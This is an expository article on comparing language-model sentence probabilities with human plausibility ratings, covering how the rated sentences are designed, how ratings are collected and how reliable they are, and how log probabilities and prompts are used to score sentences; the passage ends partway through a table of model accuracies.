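# Comparing language models with human participants on plausibility ratings

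## What a plausibility rating measures, and what a language model provides

A plausibility rating is a number a person gives a sentence to show how likely the event it describes is in the real world. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, collect these ratings for their experiments. A language model assigns any sentence a probability, based on the very large body of text it was trained on. Researchers compare the two numbers to find out how much a model can learn about everyday events from text alone, and how far its scores can replace human judgement.

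In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) asked several hundred people in the United States to rate sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" from 1 (completely implausible) to 7 (completely plausible). The instructions explained "plausible" as "likely to occur in the real world". A rater who reads the second sentence thinks about the event it describes and presumably answers 1. A language model receives the same sentence without a question. It computes the probability of each word in its place, and the researcher combines those probabilities into one score.

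Kauf and colleagues rescaled the human ratings and the model scores to run from 0 to 1. For pairs in which a person acts on a thing, the human ratings of the sensible and reversed versions differed by 0.78 on average, while the scores from five models released between 2018 and 2023 differed by only 0.19. The models usually ranked the two sentences in the same order as people did, but their scores also reflect much besides plausibility.

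### Plausibility and the notions close to it

In this comparison, plausibility is how likely people judge the described event to be in the real world, regardless of how the sentence is worded. It is easy to confuse with several related concepts.

Possibility is a weaker notion than plausibility, since an event is possible if it could happen at all. "The boy tutored the nanny" describes something possible that few people would expect. An event can't coherently be called both likely and impossible, so the two notions separate only towards the bottom of the scale. Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood (2018), in *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, had eight raters judge 450 two-sentence German stories for plausibility (1 to 5) and possibility (1 to 4). In one story, Luisa has a very small room and buys a pig to save space. In another, a doctor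 puts Alice's broken leg in a bird for ten weeks. Stories like the first averaged 1.11 for plausibility and 2.00 for possibility, while stories like the second averaged 1.02 and 1.20. The experimenters had already sorted the stories by possibility, so the gap in possibility ratings was expected, but the plausibility ratings barely differed, with both averages near the bottom of the scale.

Typicality is how common or expected an event or a participant is. A dentist repairing a bicycle is plausible but not typical of dentists. Researchers do not always distinguish typicality from plausibility. For one of their sentence sets, Kauf and colleagues used older ratings as plausibility judgements, although the raters had answered questions such as "How common is it for an actor to win an award?" on a scale from very atypical to very typical. Most actors never win an award, so a high rating probably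 reflects how well awards fit the idea of an actor, which is not quite the same as how often actors win them.

Grammaticality concerns form alone. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a grammatical English sentence about an event that makes no sense in any world. "The moon emerge" is ungrammatical but describes an ordinary event. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) uses both examples, and its argument also bears on plausibility.

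Predictability is how strongly the preceding words lead people to expect a particular next word. It is usually measured by cloze probability, the share of people who complete the sentence with that word. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026), in *Explaining away the impossible*, wrote German sentences such as "When it rained, he liked to go to work by bike". Fewer than 2 per cent of people completed such sentences with the chosen word, yet in an untimed test people judged the full sentences possible 84 per cent of the time. They judged sentences like "Every evening he wrote his thoughts in his bike" possible 5 per cent of the time. Judgements of sentences like the first also depended on the task. When students read word by word and had to answer quickly, they judged those sentences possible only 58 per cent of the time.

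Cloze probability also has a floor. In the story about the broken leg, the doctor could put the leg in a cast, a wheelchair or a bird. Almost nobody supplied endings like the wheelchair or the bird, so both kinds had a cloze probability below 0.01, but their plausibility ratings averaged 2.96 and 1.05 respectively.

### What psycholinguists do with the ratings

Researchers often collect ratings only to check their materials. An experimenter testing whether odd events slow readers down must first show that people find those events odd, and the studies of pigs, birds and bicycles needed ratings for that purpose.

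Other experiments test whether plausibility may affect how people read a sentence. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" leads readers to take the deer as the thing hunted, until "ran" forces them to reinterpret the sentence. When the deer is replaced by a plane flying over the woods, fewer people come away believing that the man hunted it. Ceháková and Chromý (2026), in *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?*, review that result and others that conflict with it, including a reading study of 2,000 participants in which the plausibility of the first misreading had no significant effect on reading times. Their own experiment, with 66 Czech sentences and 295 participants, found that cloze probability was the most robust predictor of difficulty and that plausibility had only a limited effect, on the accuracy of people's answers. This was a weak test of plausibility, since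 none of their sentences invited a clearly implausible misreading.

All this work draws on the idea of generalized event knowledge, people's stored templates of common events with their usual participants, places and outcomes. *People Use Their Knowledge of Common Events to Understand Language* (2009), a review of such experiments, concludes that even a single word activates this knowledge immediately. In *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Language Comprehension*, Metusalem, Kutas and colleagues (2010) tested how much of a template comes to mind. Thirty students read 72 short scenes while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In one scene, a blizzard closes the school and the children spend the day outside building a big "snowman", "jacket" or "towel", depending on the reader. The researchers measured the N400, a brain response that grows as a word becomes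 less expected. It was smallest for words like "snowman", largest for words like "towel", and in between for words like "jacket", although building a jacket makes no more sense than building a towel.

This result suggests that a scene about playing in the snow calls up the whole event, including warm clothes. But Metusalem and colleagues also ran an older program that scores the association between words from their distribution in texts, and the jacket words scored slightly higher with their scenes than the towel words did (0.268 against 0.220). Part of what looks like event knowledge in people may therefore be contained in the statistics of text, which is all that a text-trained language model learns from.

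### From tokens to a sentence score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Some older models, such as BERT, instead predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. A base model is trained only to predict tokens. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chatbot, is a base model trained further to follow requests.

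Kauf and colleagues left out tuned models because they wanted to know what models learn from prediction alone. The choice matters because tuning also shifts the probabilities. In *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) measured how much less unexpected an odd tool, such as a fork for digging a hole, becomes when the text has introduced Mary as "a surprising person" instead of a boring one. The standardized effect was 1.59 in the base version of Meta's Llama-3-8B and 3.79 in the tuned version. The other base models they tested also showed smaller effects than their tuned counterparts.

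A tuned model can also answer the rater's own question with a number from 1 to 7, but its answer depends on more than its knowledge of events. Hu and colleagues point out that a model could know the structure of a language well and still fail a question about whether a sentence is grammatical, if it had never seen the word "grammatical". Similarly, a model could know a lot about events and still rate them badly because it does not understand the word "plausible".

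A researcher can score a whole sentence without asking the model for a rating by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. Because the product is tiny, researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the sentence's log probability. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable sentence. Surprisal is the negative of log probability, so a word has high surprisal when the model gave it a low probability. The table gives invented probabilities for three sentences, treating each word as one token, with natural logarithms in brackets.

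| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | The instructor purchased the computer |
|---|---|---|
| The: 0.05 (−3.00) | The: 0.05 (−3.00) | The: 0.05 (−3.00) |
| teacher: 0.002 (−6.21) | laptop: 0.0005 (−7.60) | instructor: 0.0002 (−8.52) |
| bought: 0.004 (−5.52) | bought: 0.0002 (−8.52) | purchased: 0.0005 (−7.60) |
| the: 0.2 (−1.61) | the: 0.1 (−2.30) | the: 0.2 (−1.61) |
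| laptop: 0.001 (−6.91) | teacher: 0.0005 (−7.60) | computer: 0.002 (−6.21) |
| **Total: −23.25** | **Total: −29.02** | **Total: −26.94** |

The sensible sentence has a log probability 5.77 higher than its reversal, which makes it 320 times as probable. The largest part of the difference comes at "bought", because a verb of purchase is improbable after "The laptop". The third sentence describes practically the same event as the first, so a rater would give them the same rating, but it scores 3.69 lower only because its words are rarer.

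### Why the two numbers might agree, and why they might not

Language models might agree with human plausibility ratings because people write about the world. Teachers buy things in texts because they buy things in life, and a model that predicts text well has to learn some of that regularity. *Strong Prediction*, a study of the brain response called the N400, found that surprisal from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could account for the effect of plausibility on that response, whereas cloze probability and a measure of similarity to the context together could not. The paper's explanation is that cloze probability cannot distinguish a very improbable word from an extremely improbable one, and that plausibility ratings capture that difference. On this view, the wheelchair and the bird do differ in predictability, and a model's probabilities are fine-grained enough to show it.

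A short formula shows where the agreement should break down. Rohde, Futrell and Lucas (2021), in *What’s new?*, describe the probability of an utterance as

p(utterance) ∝ Σ p(meaning) × p(utterance | meaning),

where the sum runs over the meanings that a speaker might have in mind. The first factor is close to what a rater estimates. The second depends on whether anyone would bother to mention the situation, and in which words. Rohde and colleagues illustrate it with a speaker who looks into a room and announces that it is full of people, or zombies, or air. A room full of air is as plausible as anything can be, and hardly anyone reports one. Texts in general mention unusual things more often, and obvious things less often, than they occur, a tendency that researchers call reporting bias.

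Topic and word choice also affect a sentence's probability. Hu and colleagues compare "He went to the store" with "Cordelia went to the store". The two events are equally plausible, but a good model should give the first sentence a higher probability because people write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about someone named Cordelia. The content of a message can even outweigh grammar. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

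Kauf and colleagues measured how strong such influences are. When they compared sentences with near-synonymous versions, as in the first and third columns of the table, the human ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at 0.27 to 0.56. When they reversed who did what to whom in sentences like the teacher-and-laptop pair, the human ratings of the two versions correlated at −0.29, as expected if people judge the event. The models' scores correlated at 0.57 or more, because both versions contain the same common or rare words. Longer sentences got lower scores from all five models, but length had no effect on the human ratings. Each additional token adds a number that is zero or negative to the score, so "The teacher bought the laptop on Tuesday" must score below "The teacher bought the laptop", even though the added detail is ordinary.

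Word frequency can also affect whether a model chooses a possible sentence over an impossible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models did better when the word that made the sentence possible was more frequent than the word that made it impossible, and worse when it was less frequent. Typicality and relatedness to the context had effects in the same direction.

Kauf and colleagues conclude that the raw probability of a description is not a direct measure of its plausibility. They suggest that reading times are fairer than ratings for comparing model scores with human data sentence by sentence, since common words speed up readers too. Researchers who want to keep the ratings mostly compare scores within a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in only one respect, here plausibility. Word frequency and length then affect both scores about equally, provided the sentences are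 otherwise well matched.

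## Writing the sentences and collecting the human ratings

Comparing scores within a minimal pair works only if the two sentences are well matched. Researchers usually create the pair by keeping all the words and swapping the participants in the event, or by replacing a single word. Both methods can leave differences besides plausibility, which may raise or lower a model's score.

### Reversing the roles

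Role reversal makes a minimal pair by swapping who does the action and who undergoes it. Kauf and colleagues adapted their main set of 391 items from an earlier brain-imaging study.

| Type of item | Number | Original | Reversed | Effect of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate-inanimate | 128 | The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | Usually impossible |
| Animate-animate | 129 | The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | Usually unlikely but possible |
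| Reversible control | 134 | The cheerleader kissed the quarterback | The quarterback kissed the cheerleader | Still plausible |

Each sentence also has a passive version, such as "The laptop was bought by the teacher". Well over half of the items are paired with another that means nearly the same thing, like the sentence about the instructor and the computer.

The two sentences of a pair contain exactly the same words, so they have the same length and word frequencies. A program that uses only associations between words, such as those linking teachers, laptops and buying, will also give both sentences the same score.

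Reversal doesn't control how serious the violation is. "The laptop bought the teacher" is implausible because inanimate things don't buy anything. A model that has learned this very general rule could rank the pair correctly while knowing nothing about teachers. In the animate-animate items both participants are people or animals, so this shortcut isn't available. But the two versions also differ less in plausibility, because much of what one person does to another can happen the other way round. On a scale from 0 to 1, their human ratings differed by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.78 for the animate-inanimate items. The animate-animate sentences also use slightly rarer words. If a model does worse on them, the cause could be the missing animacy cue, the milder violation or the vocabulary.

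Kauf and colleagues added two other sentence sets to separate these explanations. One has 38 role reversals, such as "The cop is arresting the criminal". Both participants are animate, but the gap in ratings (0.76) was nearly as large as for the laptop items. In the other set, a person still acts on a thing, and the event is merely unlikely.

Someone also has to label one sentence in each pair as the more plausible. The human ratings contradicted these labels in about 5 per cent of the animate-animate pairs, or about six of 129. In one pair, an orderly assisting a dentist was labelled more plausible than a dentist assisting an orderly, but raters slightly preferred the dentist as the helper.

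### Replacing one word

The set of merely unlikely events comes from DTFit (Dynamic Thematic Fit), which Vassallo, Chersoni and colleagues introduced in *Event Knowledge in Sentence Processing* (2018). Thematic fit is how well a noun suits a role in an event, for example "cop" as the one who arrests. It depends on the other participants as well as the verb. People expect a journalist to check spelling or a report, and a mechanic to check brakes or an engine.

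Vassallo and colleagues started from captions that people had written for photographs, because they wanted descriptions of typical scenes. They extracted pairs of a verb and its object, kept 329 for which a typical doer was easy to imagine, and added that doer. Then they replaced the object to make the event atypical. For example, a mason building a house became a mason building a snowman, and a cook cleaning a fish became a cook cleaning a window. Smaller sets vary the instrument (a mason mixes cement with a trowel or a spoon) and the place (a student drinks beer in a pub or a classroom).

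Kauf and colleagues used 395 pairs of sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". They also name a different recruitment website from the original paper's, so their ratings may come from a later, larger version of the dataset, which Vassallo and colleagues were still extending in 2018.

This design holds the doer, the verb and the sentence structure constant, and the object is always a thing. The object itself can vary, as can its frequency, its length and its association with the other words. A model may score "award" higher than "battle" because texts about actors often mention awards, and the pair alone can't show whether it has learned anything more about what actors do. Vassallo and colleagues checked one alternative explanation for the human ratings by having people judge how common it is for a mason to build *something*, to make sure that the rating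 of the whole event depended on the object.

Researchers who replace words often balance frequency and length across the whole set of items. Quante and colleagues completed their German stories with nouns that were similar, on average, in frequency, length and number of similarly spelled words across the expected, unexpected and implausible conditions. Over half of the nouns appeared in all three conditions, each time in a different story. The endings of a single story can still be badly matched, but the differences should average out across stories.

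The endings were no longer balanced for frequency and length once the researchers used the ratings to divide the implausible ones into possible and impossible. The impossible endings were about twice as frequent in a German corpus (2,659 occurrences against 1,369) and shorter (6.6 letters against 7.8). Since language models favour frequent words, a model could appear to assign higher probability to the impossible events in these stories than to the possible ones.

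A replacement word can also be more or less related to its context, and some sentence sets, such as the one in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, vary this deliberately.

### Sets with more than two steps

A pair of sentences tests only whether a model puts two events in the right order. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for writing sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs the action and become less plausible in steps. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible).

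Such sets take a lot of work to write, so Baghel and colleagues had language models write them for 60 verbs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced a fully acceptable set for 28 per cent of the verbs in a single attempt, and for 75 per cent when it could revise its work after feedback. GPT-5.1 also did the grading, so these rates are not independent evidence of quality. The four doers also had to look different in a photograph, because the method is meant to supply picture-based tests too.

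The failures show why it is hard to write sentences for the middle of the scale. Almost anyone can eat, drink, tickle or pay, so these verbs have no typical doer. So few occupations involve towing, ironing or erasing that the models could not produce a suitable "somewhat implausible" person. Like DTFit, the design does not control the frequency or length of the word that changes.

### Wording the question

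Rating studies ask different questions, which may affect the ratings. Kauf and colleagues asked how likely an event is, while the DTFit raters judged how common it is. Ceháková and Chromý included "Mark's classmate is a junior world champion in curling" in their rating study as an example of something unusual but possible. A rater might well find the sentence believable, since somebody has to be the junior champion, but a rater asked how common it is for a classmate to be a curling champion would presumably choose the lowest number.

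The ends of the scale also need definitions. Ceháková and Chromý described a completely plausible sentence as one whose content seems sensible and likely, and a completely implausible one as nonsensical, weird, or about a highly unlikely or impossible scenario. Under these definitions, raters have good reason to give impossible and absurd events the same rating. Ceháková and Chromý also collected separate ratings of naturalness, meaning how comprehensible, error-free and easy to use a sentence is. Without a separate naturalness scale, raters may give a sentence a lower plausibility rating because its wording is clumsy.

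Researchers disagree about whether to give raters examples. Szewczyk and Federmeier (2021), in *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions*, had people rate separately how expected and how plausible a sentence ending was, and gave examples to make the difference clear. Quante and colleagues also asked for two judgements, plausibility and possibility, but gave no examples, to avoid biasing the raters. Examples seem the safer choice when the two notions are this easy to confuse, although raters may then copy the researcher's idea of plausibility rather than use their own.

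### Scales, fillers and lists

A scale from 1 to 7 is common, and some newer studies use a slider with 100 points. A slider can record smaller differences, but it does not help much where raters see none. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) used a scale from 0 to 100 for sentences describing events from probable to inconceivable, and found that ratings of impossible and inconceivable events were indistinguishable near zero. A forced ranking avoids this problem because people can't give all the sentences the lowest score. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) uses forced rankings of 12 sentences. Rankings show the order of the events but not how far apart people think they are.

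People also tend to spread their answers over the whole scale. If all the sentences in a study are fairly plausible, the least plausible may get a rating as low as 2. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding fillers, which are extra sentences that they don't analyse. Ceháková and Chromý mixed their 66 sentences with 60 fillers, of which 20 were highly plausible, 20 were unusual but possible, and 20 were highly implausible, such as "A young zebra hunted a lioness in a savanna." The fillers showed raters what the ends of the scale meant. The 66 sentences received average ratings between 61 and 76 out of 100, as one would hope for sentences that aren't obvious nonsense. Szewczyk and Federmeier got a similar effect by mixing sentences from several experiments.

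A rater who sees both "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" will notice what the study is about, and may rate each sentence by contrast with the other. Researchers avoid this by giving each rater a list with only one version of each item. They usually use a Latin square, which rotates the versions across the lists so that every version gets ratings and every rater sees the same number of sentences from each condition. Ceháková and Chromý had six versions of each item and 111 raters, or about 18 raters per version.

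With lists, different people rate the two sentences of a pair, and one group may be more generous than the other. Averaging over many raters reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some studies instead show each rater every version and accept the risk that raters will contrast them. In the study by Quante and colleagues, each rater judged every story, and so saw the broken leg with all three endings. Lists are better for a comparison with language models, because a model normally scores each sentence without having seen the other version, and lists put people in roughly the same position.

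### The protocol of Kauf and colleagues

For their main set, Kauf and colleagues recruited 966 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and accepted only internet addresses in the United States. They divided the sentences into 32 lists, and each person completed one to three. The median time was 20.6 minutes and the pay was $4.25. Participants were paid regardless of their ratings, as long as they passed attention checks and didn't leave too many answers blank.

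Kauf and colleagues kept a person's data only if that person:

- reported being in the USA;
- was proficient in English at a native level, going by the person's own report and two sentence-completion trials;
- left fewer than 20 per cent of the answers blank;
- followed the instructions in the attention checks, such as "Please select the leftmost option";
- rated the plausible animate-inanimate sentences at least one point higher than the implausible ones.

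These rules left 658 people, about 68 per cent of those recruited. Each sentence had 18 to 27 ratings, with an average of 22.9.

Kauf and colleagues report human accuracy, the share of pairs in which the plausible version has the higher average rating, as 1.00 for the animate-inanimate items and 0.95 for the animate-animate ones. The perfect score is partly a result of the one-point rule, which selected people by their answers to the same animate-inanimate items. Anyone who saw no difference in plausibility between teachers buying laptops and laptops buying teachers was excluded from the human average.

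The rule probably has little effect on accuracy. If a quarter of the raters had answered at random and stayed in the data, the average gap between the two versions in the human ratings would have shrunk from 0.78 to about 0.59. With some 23 ratings behind each average, the plausible version would still have been rated higher in practically every pair. Even the reduced gap would have been about three times the models' gap of 0.19.

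The 38 arresting-the-criminal items support this reading, because Kauf and colleagues did not apply the one-point rule to them. They kept 96 of 100 raters, and human accuracy was again 1.00. This evidence is limited because the set is small, its events are clear-cut and each sentence had 48 ratings. The animate-animate accuracy of 0.95 is also less exposed to the problem because the rule was not based on those items, although removing careless raters must have helped there too.

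One study lost 4 per cent of its raters and the other lost 32 per cent. They used the same exclusion rules, except that the first study left out the one-point rule and the sentence-completion trials. Those two rules probably account for many of the 308 exclusions, unless the two groups of recruits were very different.

A researcher can avoid the circularity by using separate questions to screen out careless people, so that the screening doesn't require the answer that the study goes on to report. Vassallo and colleagues inserted eight questions about synonyms, such as whether "help" and "entertain" can mean the same thing, and excluded anyone who got fewer than 70 per cent right. For *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024) wrote 20 clearly plausible or implausible check sentences and discarded all the ratings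 of anyone who failed one.

The protocols vary a lot in size, and the newer ones are not larger:

| Study | Scale | Ratings per sentence | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassallo and colleagues, 2018 | 1 to 7 | Groups of 20 | Native speakers of British or American English, online |
| Quante and colleagues, 2018 | 1 to 5 | 8 | German speakers |
| Szewczyk and Federmeier, 2021 | 1 to 7 | 23 to 36 | Mechanical Turk workers |
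| Kauf and colleagues, 2022, main set | 1 to 7 | 18 to 27 | Mechanical Turk workers in the US |
| Eichel and Schulte im Walde, 2024 | Slider from 1 to 5, no middle answer | 8 to 12 | Mechanical Turk workers in the US and UK |
| Ceháková and Chromý, 2026 | 100-point slider | About 18 | Czech students |
| Baghel and colleagues, 2026 | Four ordered categories | 8 | Undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics |

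Baghel and colleagues used eight trained volunteers instead of crowdsourcing. Each volunteer rated all 120 sentences, in 30 sets of four, and so saw all four versions of every event. This makes the ratings easy to compare but reintroduces the contrast problem.

### How many raters are enough

Split-half reliability measures how much the average ratings would change with different raters. The researcher randomly divides the raters into two halves, computes each sentence's average rating in each half, and correlates the two sets. Repeating this with many random divisions makes the result less dependent on any one split. Szewczyk and Federmeier found a median correlation of 0.91 over 100 splits, with an average of 31 raters per sentence. Split-half reliability also determines the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach given the noise in the human ratings.

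Each half contains only about 15 raters, so 0.91 understates the reliability of the full group. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction, predicts the reliability of an average over k raters from the reliability of a single rater:

r(k) = k × r(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × r(1))

Working backwards from 0.91 gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.40. The formula then predicts the following values for groups of other sizes.

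| Raters per sentence | 1 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reliability | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Going from 8 raters to 20 improves reliability noticeably, and going from 20 to 31 adds little. These values apply to materials like those of Szewczyk and Federmeier, though, because a correlation depends on how much the sentences differ in plausibility. A set that includes obvious nonsense will show high reliability with few raters, since everyone can tell the nonsense from the rest. The same raters may agree much less about sentences in the middle of the scale.

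A study that only needs the correct order within each pair should compare the gap between the two average ratings with its standard error. If individual ratings of a sentence have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the 7-point scale, and 23 people rate each version, the standard error of the gap is about 0.44 points, or 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is negligible for the laptop pairs, whose gap was 0.78. But the gap between "The nomad cherished the clergyman" and its reversal was 0.11, less than two standard errors, so a different group of 23 raters might have reversed the order. Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters, so it may be more sensible to drop such pairs than to collect enough ratings to determine their order.

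### What the average hides

An average of 4 on a 7-point scale can mean that everyone chose 4, or that half the raters chose 1 and the other half 7. Eichel and Schulte im Walde built their dataset to study such disagreement. They took subject-verb-object events from Wikipedia and treated them as plausible. They made implausible events by replacing two of the three words at random. Both groups ranged from concrete words ("rain breaks belly") to abstract ones ("humour requires merger"). The dataset has 15,571 ratings of 1,733 events.

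Raters agreed with the labels much more often for the plausible events than for the implausible ones. The table shows how many events had at least 70 per cent of their raters on the same side.

| | Majority said plausible | Majority said implausible | No such majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events from Wikipedia (862) | 622 | 11 | 229 |
| Events with replaced words (871) | 309 | 46 | 516 |

Only 5 per cent of the events meant to be implausible were clearly rated implausible. This is partly because replacing words at random often produces something acceptable. Replacing only one word gave events like "jurisdiction evaluates reaction", so the researchers decided to replace two. They also found that raters were more likely to call an event plausible when its words were abstract. Their explanation is that a concrete phrase like "rain breaks belly" clashes with a fixed mental image, while abstract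 words leave room for a cooperative reader to invent an interpretation. That seems right for "humour requires merger", which a reader could take to be about two comedy clubs.

Some of the pattern probably comes from the protocol. The slider started in the middle and raters had to move it, so a person with no opinion still had to choose a side. Eichel and Schulte im Walde removed people who called more than 75 per cent of the Wikipedia events they rated implausible, but had no rule for people who found everything plausible. This would push the ratings upwards, and 69 per cent of them were 4 or 5. The researchers also removed people whose answers overlapped too little with everyone else's. This is a reasonable way to exclude random clicking, but it will also have removed some people who sincerely disagreed.

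In the four-step sets of Baghel and colleagues, raters disagreed most about the "somewhat implausible" sentences, like the one about the hockey player, which are near the boundary between plausible and implausible. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between pairs of human raters averaged 0.529 when only identical answers counted, and 0.806 when close answers got partial credit. So people mostly agreed on the order of the events but differed by about a step in how they rated them. The 30 sets included some that the automatic check had rejected, so agreement on well-made sets may be higher.

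Adding raters makes an average more precise, but it doesn't remove real differences of opinion. Eichel and Schulte im Walde give the example of humans having human rights. Most people would call this plausible, but not everyone accepts it and not every country has such laws, so a low rating can be a considered answer. They published the individual ratings and the distribution of answers for each event alongside the majority labels, so other researchers can check whether a model's rating that differs from the average is a mistake or matches a minority opinion.

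## Getting a plausibility score from a language model

To compare a model with the human ratings, the researcher needs a plausibility score from the model for each sentence. The researcher can either compute the score from the probabilities the model gives the sentence's tokens or ask the model to rate the sentence, as one would ask a person. The two methods can give very different results for the same model, and which one works better seems to depend on the model's size.

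### Scores from probabilities

The basic score is the summed log probability. For a sentence with tokens w₁ to wₙ it is

S = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

The sum doesn't correct for any confound, so it is only safe for comparing the two sentences of a minimal pair. The mean log probability, S / n, divides the sum by the number of tokens, which removes most of the effect of length. The table below adds a fourth sentence to the earlier example, with invented probabilities of 0.05 for "on" and 0.02 for "Tuesday".

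| Sentence | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | 5 | −23.25 | −4.65 |
| The teacher bought the laptop on Tuesday | 7 | −30.16 | −4.31 |
| The instructor purchased the computer | 5 | −26.94 | −5.39 |
| The laptop bought the teacher | 5 | −29.02 | −5.80 |

Summing the log probabilities of a sentence's tokens penalizes length, so a sentence about a teacher buying a laptop on Tuesday can score lower than one about a laptop buying a teacher. Taking the mean corrects for length but not for word frequency, so replacing "teacher" with the rarer word "instructor" still lowers the score considerably.

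The mean also introduces a distortion, because models split some words into several tokens. In the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, "picture" is one token, while "picnic" is "pic" plus "nic". Suppose a model gives "picture" a probability of 0.001 in some context, gives "pic" the same probability, and then gives "nic" 0.5. "Picnic" is half as probable as "picture", but its mean log probability per token is higher, at −3.80 against −6.91. This matters most when the researcher averages over a short stretch of text. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) averages this way for ambiguous Turkish sentences, comparable to "the student of the teacher who retired", where knowledge of the world suggests who retired. It compares the mean log probabilities of two possible continuations and treats the one with the higher mean as the model's choice.

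If the sentences of a pair differ only in the last word, the researcher can score that word alone. The surprisal of an ending e after a prefix c is

surprisal(e) = −log P(e | c),

added up over the tokens of e if there are several. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, applied this idea to 395 DTFit pairs, comparing for example the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". The length and rare words of the prefix no longer matter, but the frequency of the ending does. A researcher can reduce that effect by subtracting the log probability of the same ending after a neutral prefix. The result then measures how strongly the ending goes with its context, which is closer to semantic relatedness than to plausibility. The method doesn't suit role reversals, whose two versions already differ at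 the second word.

BERT and other models that read in both directions need a different score. The researcher hides one word at a time, notes the probability the model gives the hidden word, and adds up the logarithms. This is the pseudo-log-likelihood:

PLL = Σ log P(wᵢ | all the other words).

Left-to-right models score each word using only the words before it, so they give "laptop" the same probability in "The laptop bought the teacher" whatever follows. The pseudo-log-likelihood also uses the later words, so it can count "laptop" as unlikely because of the rest of the sentence. However, it is not the probability of the sentence. In a fixed phrase like "Hong Kong", each word makes the other easy to predict, so both count as nearly certain. The same problem arises within a word when only part of it is hidden, such as "nic" in "picnic". Hu and Levy avoided this by hiding whole words when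 they scored full sentences with Flan-T5, a family of Google models that learned to fill gaps in text.

### Asking the model

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compares summed log probabilities with four prompts on the role reversals and DTFit pairs described above.

| Format | What the prompt contains | Allowed answers |
|---|---|---|
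| Sentence choice | Both sentences of a pair, and the question which is more plausible | 1 or 2 |
| Yes/no question | One sentence, and the question whether it is plausible | Yes or No |
| Yes/no question with a definition | The same, after a definition of a plausible situation as one that commonly occurs | Yes or No |
| Rating | One sentence, and a scale from completely implausible to completely plausible | 1 to 7 |

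A model may reply with a comment instead of an answer. Researchers can prevent this with software that restricts the model's output to allowed tokens. Kauf and colleagues also let the models write up to 20 tokens freely and searched the text for a valid answer, with roughly the same results.

If the researcher can see the probabilities of the possible answers, they hold more information than the answer itself. *OrLog* (2026), a system that checks facts about people and things for complex searches, asks a model whether a statement is true or false and computes

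score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

This turns a two-way answer into a number between 0 and 1. For ratings, the equivalent is an average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities:

rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 7 × P(7),

with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide to collecting word ratings from models, illustrate this with the familiarity of "zucchini" on a scale from 1 to 5. If the model gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.1, the answer 4 a probability of 0.5 and the answer 5 a probability of 0.4, the weighted average is 4.3. The single most likely answer would be 4, and a great many other words would get exactly the same score.

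Sentence choice has a problem with order, since a model may favour the answer "1" whatever the sentences are. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked each question in both orders. Their preference score for sentence A is

½ × [(log P("1") − log P("2")) with A first + (log P("2") − log P("1")) with A second].

If a model favours "1" by the same margin in both orders, the two parts cancel and the preference is zero.

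### Log probabilities and prompts in small models from 2023

Kauf and colleagues tested Mistral, Falcon and MPT in 2024, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. All three are open models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The next table gives their accuracy, the share of sentence pairs in which the plausible sentence had the higher log probability. Guessing would give 0.50.

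| Pairs | People | Mistral base | Mistral tuned | Falcon base | Falcon tuned | MPT base | MPT tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate-inanimate reversals | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Animate-animate reversals | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DTFit | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

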